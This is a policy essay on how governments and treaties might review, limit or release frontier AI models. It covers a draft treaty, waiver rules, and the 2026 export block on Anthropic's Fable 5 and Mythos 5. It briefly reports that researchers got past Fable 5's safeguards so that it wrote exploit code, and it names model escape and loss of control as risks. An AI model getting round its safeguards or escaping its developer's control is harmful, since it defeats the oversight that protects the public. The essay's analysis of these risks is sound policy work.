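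The draft acknowledges that it would give up useful new abilities and the American lead, and hurt AI companies and financial markets. To limit the loss, people could keep using existing models. Officials could also exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities they considered safe, even above the limit. Either member of the Executive Council could veto an exemption.

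These exemptions resemble the one for DDT but use a different test. A country can use DDT despite its dangers because it prevents malaria. Under the draft, officials would exempt a medical model because they thought it safe, and even an enormous expected benefit wouldn't excuse a substantial danger. Scher and colleagues weighed benefits against risks when they wrote the rules, and concluded that even a 10 percent chance of extinction was unacceptable. Reviewers applying those rules would mostly consider only safety.

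#### Outsiders and suspected cheats

Like the Montreal Protocol, the draft puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Only members could own large groups of AI chips or the equipment for making them. Officials would normally refuse sales of either to non-members, and exports of other advanced computer chips would also need their approval. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, so they wouldn't lose all the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues present the right to own chips as a reason to join.

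They have some grounds for thinking the ban would work. By their account, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the chips' finest features. But China is building its own supply chain, and the ban would weaken if outsiders kept improving their methods. If the number of operations needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after four years an outsider would need 1/81 of the computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China made an agreement but nobody enforced it elsewhere, it would last perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up.

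If trade restrictions and sanctions failed, any member with credible evidence that a developer was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions" against it. These could include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit the damage and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

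The draft treaty's rule is almost the reverse of the naval escalator clause. An outsider's dangerous project would permit members to stop it, but not to build their own. The evidence problem remains, and a mistake could start a war. The member that wanted to attack would judge the evidence first, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft would also presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. In 1938, treating silence as proof led to larger battleships, and this similar presumption could help to justify an air strike.

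If a member of the treaty were suspected of cheating, inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to agree to each inspection, and China could block one of a Chinese laboratory, just as the United States could block one of an American laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the two countries' power to block inspections by letting them collect their own intelligence and see everything the treaty's inspectors find. Even so, the rival claim would be hardest to settle for China and the United States, which are the countries most likely to make it.

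#### Leaving the treaty

A member could withdraw for the same reasons as under the nuclear treaty, but would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Inspectors would check that it could no longer build a dangerous system. After leaving, it could still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go further than any withdrawal clause they found.

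The draft treaty is meant to stop a country from joining, acquiring chips and chipmaking equipment, and then leaving to use them. It would let the Executive Council refuse to transfer chipmaking equipment to a member that seemed likely to leave. That should work against a small country that depends on others for its chips. It is much less convincing against the United States or China, since no inspector could force either to give up its data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger methods, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Each government would have to accept a serious weakness in its own infrastructure in return for the same power over the other's.

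The draft treaty can't remove the temptation to race either. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to compare the danger of a secret project with the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. This is the same claim about rivals, and the leaders would be judging it without a neutral reviewer.

### A cap with room for other countries

The 2026 Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* gives more weight to what countries would lose. It proposes that the United States and China limit the new data-centre capacity they build, measured in gigawatts of electrical power. Other countries could join and might get permission to build more to serve their own people.

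The post argues that a slowdown would also benefit AI companies. Businesses are years away from making full use of existing models, while developers keep spending more on the next ones. If every developer slowed down together, their income could catch up with their spending. China would gain time to increase demand at home, and the United States could fix its electricity supply. The post predicts that share prices would fall, but argues that a fall now would be better than a larger one later.

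This is closer to how the ozone treaty treated developing countries, which got extra time and money to adapt, than to the draft's nearly uniform ban. But it would limit the use of AI as well as the training of new models, because both need data centres. If demand for existing models grew faster than the cap, customers would lose services that posed little danger. The post also doesn't explain what members would do about a country that refused to join, or who would decide how much extra capacity each country needed.

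The extra capacity could create a new rival inside the treaty. A data centre that runs a country's health service can also train a more powerful model undetected unless inspectors can tell the two uses apart. The post proposes an inspection agency modelled on the nuclear one, but it would limit how many data centres countries build, not how they use them. A country could therefore use its data centres for training and catch up with the United States and China without exceeding its limit.

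## Who should weigh these considerations, and under what limits?

An inspector can count data centres, but nobody can count the consequences of refusing a model. Somebody has to judge them. A reviewing body could assign that job in four ways:

- Safety-only review: technical reviewers judge the model's own risks and nothing else.
- Full balancing: the same reviewers weigh those risks against everything a refusal might cause.
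- Political override: reviewers judge only safety, but a political body may overrule them if it does so in public and gives reasons.
- Capped balancing: reviewers may weigh the consequences of refusal, but only for models below a fixed risk ceiling.

The table applies them to three invented models and expresses all losses from refusal in the same unit as each model's own risk. The ordinary safety limit is 0.1 percent, and the ceiling is 1 percent.

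| Model | Its own risk | Risk from refusing it, according to its developer | Safety-only review | Full balancing | Political override | Capped balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.01% | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| B | 0.5% | 0.8% | Refuse | Approve | Refuse unless overruled | Approve |
| C | 2% | 3% | Refuse | Approve | Refuse unless overruled | Refuse |

Balancing can be stricter than a safety test. Model A, for example, is fairly safe but does almost no good, so reviewers using either kind of balancing would refuse it.

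### Reviewers who judge only the model

In a safety-only review, experts answer questions they can investigate, such as whether a model helps novices make a virus. They don't need secret intelligence about a foreign laboratory. A developer gains nothing by exaggerating the threat from a rival, because the reviewers ignore the rival. American and Chinese officials who disagree about which country should lead might still agree that a model is too good at designing pathogens.

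Anthropic (2026), a developer, published the most detailed recent proposal of this kind in June 2026. Its framework would regulate companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would check their risk assessments.

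A government agency could act if a company skipped these steps, chose an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options and suggests that governments might start with lighter measures.

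The framework includes no instruction for the agency to weigh a model's benefits or a rival's progress. One optional safeguard would nearly forbid this by barring the agency from favouring or penalising a developer for reasons unrelated to its model's test record and dangerous abilities. Another would make the agency rely on the evaluators' findings instead of acting on its own view of the risk.

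A model's benefits and competition from rivals could still influence the result in two ways. The agency "may" seek a remedy, so it could decline to act without explaining why. Whoever decides which risks are significant could also take rivals and benefits into account. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives that July, leaves similar room for discretion. Licensed verifiers would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe, and whoever defines "acceptable" could set a looser standard because of competition with China.

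In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that democracies should share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. He leaves competition with rivals to officials other than safety reviewers, and doesn't ask for gentler safety tests. This division of labour is a good answer to the objection that safety-only review ignores the race, because export officials can slow a foreign developer directly, whereas a reviewer can only hope that approving an American model will affect that developer.

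This division of responsibility works less well when the refusal itself causes the harm. If hospitals need a model this month to repair their software, no export official can provide a substitute. Reviewers who foresee that harm but aren't allowed to mention it will be tempted to understate the model's risk instead.

### Reviewers who weigh everything

Full balancing avoids that pretence, because reviewers who think refusal would kill more people than approval can say so and act on it. It also makes one institution responsible for the whole decision. The Food and Drug Administration already makes a similar but narrower judgement about patients.

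But the experts who understand a model's abilities have no special knowledge of Chinese politics, and they don't have access to much of the evidence. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about hostile groups and weaknesses in society's defences. An international body would have to rely on a member's spies for information about a secret foreign project, and that member might want the project's competitor approved.

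Applicants would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the developers of models B and C overstated the risk of refusal threefold. The true risks would be about 0.27 percent for B and 1 percent for C, so approving B would raise the total risk by roughly 0.2 percentage points and approving C would raise it by a full point, even though the reviewers had followed their rules perfectly.

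Koessler and colleagues expect companies to exploit uncertainty even when they estimate the risks of their own models. As a remedy, they suggest splitting an estimate into parts. One group could judge how much a model helps terrorists think of a biological attack, another how much it helps them obtain the material, and so on. Reviewers could treat claims about rivals similarly, with separate panels estimating how soon the rival will finish, how dangerous its system will be, and how approval would change its plans. The panels would be harder to lobby if they didn't know which applicant their answers would help.

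Such panels couldn't stop the argument from reinforcing itself. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company may count the systems it expects from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The panels also couldn't settle how bad it would be for a rival to lead, because that is a value judgement. An American reviewer and a Chinese one could disagree about it without either making a technical mistake, and the losing government would have little reason to accept the result.

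### Politicians who overrule the reviewers

Under a political override, reviewers publish an honest finding that the model is too dangerous, and elected leaders decide whether to release it anyway. Leaders can see secret intelligence, and voters can remove them. The reviewers also have less reason to distort their estimates, since the leaders are responsible for weighing the risks of refusal.

Published reasons can restrain a politician. In 2011, for example, the Food and Drug Administration concluded that girls of any age could safely buy the morning-after pill Plan B One-Step without a prescription. The American health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, publicly overruled it, arguing that the maker hadn't shown that the youngest girls could use the pill properly. In 2013 a federal judge compared that explanation with the evidence, called the decision political and scientifically unjustified,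 and ordered the government to lift the age limits.

A judge would find it much harder to check an override based on a rival's secret project. The government could publish its conclusion, such as the date by which it expects the rival to finish, without revealing how it knows. A committee of legislators or judges with security clearance could examine the underlying evidence. Neither measure would satisfy a foreign government, which would have to trust the other country's committee.

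The White House budget office (OMB) allows exceptions to AI safeguards in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which covers government agencies' own use of AI. Agencies must test systems with serious consequences before use, keep monitoring them, and have people oversee them. If an agency can't reduce a system's risks properly, it must stop using the system. But the agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work.

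The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is a shorter and looser rule covering weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Besides the standard weapons review, three senior officials must approve certain systems before development, and three must approve them again before troops use them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

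| | Budget office memorandum (2025) | Pentagon directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may waive | The agency's chief AI officer | The Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| What they may waive | A required safeguard for a particular system | Senior review, but not the standard weapons review |
| Grounds | The safeguard would raise overall risk or block critical work | Urgent military need |

The budget office's first ground for an exception is the risk-tradeoff argument. It compares one danger with another, so an agency can't use it just to save money. The second ground is much broader, since most agencies regard their own work as critical. "Urgent military need" is broader still, and it resembles the claim that a rival is about to get ahead. In both cases, the institution that wants the system also decides whether it needs the exception.

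Disclosure partly makes up for this. Agencies must track their waivers, report them to the budget office and disclose them to the public, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative provision under which the defence secretary would have to notify Congress of each weapons waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the system and the expected duration. The notice could include a classified annex. An override for AI models could adopt all of these requirements and add an expiry date, so that a government would have to justify the override again once it knew more about the rival.

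A government can also loosen a safeguard such as this directive for everybody at once instead of granting exceptions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, to keep pace with AI. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid update could shorten testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force.

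Overrides are hardest for international bodies because no single government can do the overruling. If every member had a veto, China and the United States could each block any override that helped the other's developers. If a majority were enough, the countries that voted no would still share the danger. Members of the ozone treaty did decide together on pesticide exemptions for farmers after hearing from experts, but an exemption for one country's farmers did not reduce another country's military power.

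### A ceiling that no argument can lift

Capped balancing lets reviewers count true claims about the risks of refusal while limiting the damage from false ones. With a ceiling of 1 percent, a developer that invented a rival could add at most one percentage point of risk with any one model. Full balancing has no such limit, since a frightening enough rival could justify any level of risk. States can also agree on a ceiling before they know whose model will exceed it, which makes a ceiling easier to accept than a ruling on a particular company.

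Regulators in other fields already use something similar. Koessler and colleagues note that official guidance often excludes benefits once a risk is above the limit. But an AI regulator has no standard limit to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

The limit could also fall as the number of possible deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe is

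highest acceptable yearly probability = 1 ÷ (100,000 × *N*²)

for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people. Ten deaths may have a probability of 1 in 100,000, a hundred deaths 1 in 10 million, and a thousand deaths 1 in a billion. Each tenfold rise in deaths requires a hundredfold fall in probability. If regulators extended the formula to the death of everyone alive, no test could ever show that a model met it. A ceiling of 1 percent, or even 0.01 percent, is therefore extraordinarily lenient by the standards of nuclear engineering.

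Whether a risk ceiling covers each AI model separately or all models together matters as much as how high it is. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, but replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If an AI ceiling applied to each model separately, the total risk could grow with the number of models. Twenty models at 1 percent each would together carry an 18 percent chance of catastrophe if their risks were independent. A ceiling on the total would prevent that, but reviewers would have to divide the permitted risk among developers, and companies might hurry to apply before others used it up.

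The most serious difficulty is measuring the risk. A ceiling of 1 percent is of little use if reviewers can't tell 0.5 percent from 5, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. Experts would work out how a particular ability could lead to deaths, estimate the level at which the risk would become too high, and test models for that ability. A ceiling built this way might require specified safeguards before the sale of any model able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, whatever a rival is doing.

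Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. That flexibility is sensible for a company learning to use a new method, but it would weaken a risk ceiling meant to hold under pressure, because a developer could always call the estimate unreliable.

A ceiling will also sometimes lead to the wrong decision. If model C's developer is telling the truth, refusing the model leaves the world one percentage point worse off. Supporters can reply that such cases are rare, because approving a model that is itself high-risk helps only if the approval greatly changes what the rival does. A government convinced that it faces such a case may ignore the ceiling anyway, but it would have to break the rule openly.

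Reviewers and politicians could also share the work under a ceiling on risk. Reviewers would decide whether a model exceeded the ceiling, and politicians could overrule a refusal only if the model didn't. Each group would mostly answer questions within its competence, and a false claim about a rival could do only limited harm. Governments would still have to agree on the ceiling. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set one, but they don't say which country's regulators should set it for everyone else.

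### How the US government decided in 2026

American officials faced these choices in the summer of 2026 with few rules to guide them. President Trump was due on 21 May to sign an order on reviewing AI models, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS reported that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

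The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the review voluntary. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with the officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

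Trump's fear of losing the lead therefore influenced the general rule before any particular model was under review. This is better than considering that fear case by case, because the shorter period applies to every developer and nobody can get it by exaggerating. The classified tests also give secret information to people who can evaluate it, although outsiders can't check where the agency sets the threshold.

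Ten days later the government went much further than the order provided for. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. On the evening of 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreigner could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

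| Date | Decision | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Foreigners need a licence to use either model | Military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models |
| 26 June | Approved organisations may use Mythos 5 | Progress in talks with Anthropic, and appropriate safeguards |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls | A new evaluation of the risk of diversion |

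Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) gives the reason for the block. When Lutnick lifted it after 18 days, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Competition with China thus appeared as a reason both to stop the models and to release them. A reviewer told to consider rivals could cite them for or against almost any decision.

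The immediate cause of the block was that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the block removed little danger, because foreign intelligence services already had this ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said the company hadn't responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

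The block also had drawbacks that the letter, as reported, didn't address. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. Anthropic restored access to the models partly by adding a filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. British officials began to examine how losing access to American models would affect Britain's economy and defences.

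The government's procedure was harder to defend than the idea that it should have some power to act. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law applied at all, since a foreigner who types a question into a model never receives the model itself. It also notes that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but restricted users from every country. Garekar explains that officials used an export law because the United States had no safety law for AI.

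If the bypass had exposed Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, a long hearing would have been dangerous. Anthropic's June framework has a better answer for such emergencies. An agency could impose a temporary restriction at once, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

### Would a regulator create queues?

In August the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for slow service. His two main predictions were that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the rules would handicap the United States because China wouldn't adopt them (quoted in Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

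A queue forms when developers submit models faster than reviewers can finish them. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and a team needs a month for each. Two teams could review only 24, so the backlog would grow by six models a year, and after two years a new applicant would wait six months for its review to begin. Three teams could review 36 and would mostly keep up. Sacks's prediction is plausible for an agency with too few staff, which is likely at first because qualified testers are scarce. In June, OpenAI had already called the government's reviews of its own model unsustainable. But a legislature can prevent the backlog by funding enough teams and applying the rules only to the most capable models.

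How far review sets back American developers depends on whether it delays release or training. If reviewers test a model before release, its developer can train the next one in the meantime. Customers wait and the company loses income, but research continues, so a month's review shortens the American lead by less than a month. Requiring approval before training would shorten the lead more, though it would also guard against theft and accidents inside the company.

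Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that Americans won the Cold War with strict controls on nuclear material. Neither point fully answers Sacks, because labelling rules don't delay a new model and American safety inspections weren't helping the Soviet Union catch up. The reply does show that a country can regulate a technology and still lead in it, which Sacks's slogan implies is doubtful.

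Sacks's objection to concentrated power is stronger. He thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and in June a single cabinet member, Lutnick, cut off two models worldwide in one evening. But that happened without the agency Sacks opposes. A law that listed the permitted grounds for a cutoff, treated developers equally and let them appeal would have left Lutnick with less discretion.

### Releasing a model in stages

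Much of the conflict comes from treating approval and refusal as the only choices. A staged release gives a model first to a few users who can do a lot of good with it, then to more people as evidence accumulates. Suppose, in invented units, that releasing a hacking model to everyone would do 100 units of good and 80 of harm, while giving it only to hospitals, banks and software companies would do 60 of good and 4 of harm. The limited release would then have a net benefit of 56 units, compared with 20 for the full release.

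| Decision | Good | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to selected defenders | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| Release to everyone | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Reviewers who could only approve or refuse would be right to release the model to everyone, since a net benefit of 20 units is better than none. If they can also choose the limited release, they should go no further. A developer that wanted a wider release would have to show that another 40 units of good were worth another 76 of harm. It couldn't count the benefits to hospitals, because the hospitals would already have the model. Stopping at the limited release gives up 40 units of good, instead of the 100 that refusal would give up.

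Anthropic's June release worked roughly this way. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but the public got Fable 5, which has heavy safeguards, and selected defenders got Mythos 5, which has fewer. Lutnick's partial reversal on 26 June was also a limited release, restoring Mythos 5 to approved organisations while Fable 5 stayed blocked. Even a government worried about Chinese military intelligence could let American defenders use the model before settling every question about the public version.

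A limited release can also weaken the argument about rivals. With fewer users, a competitor has fewer chances to train on the model's answers, and the country's defenders still get the protection that was supposed to justify general approval. But staged release controls who has access, so it helps mainly with misuse. It does much less to stop a model from escaping its developer's computers, or a thief from copying it before anyone outside has used it. To address those dangers, the first stage would have to come during training, with a check before each large increase in the model's abilities.

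Whoever chooses the early users also holds a valuable power. Axios reported that Lutnick's letter let him change the list of approved organisations "at any time", so a company that offended the government could lose its access. An international body would face complaints from countries whose hospitals came last. It could publish its criteria, reserve places for defenders in poorer countries, and state in advance which test results would lead to the next stage of release. Without a date for the next decision, a limited release could in effect become a refusal for everyone outside the first group.
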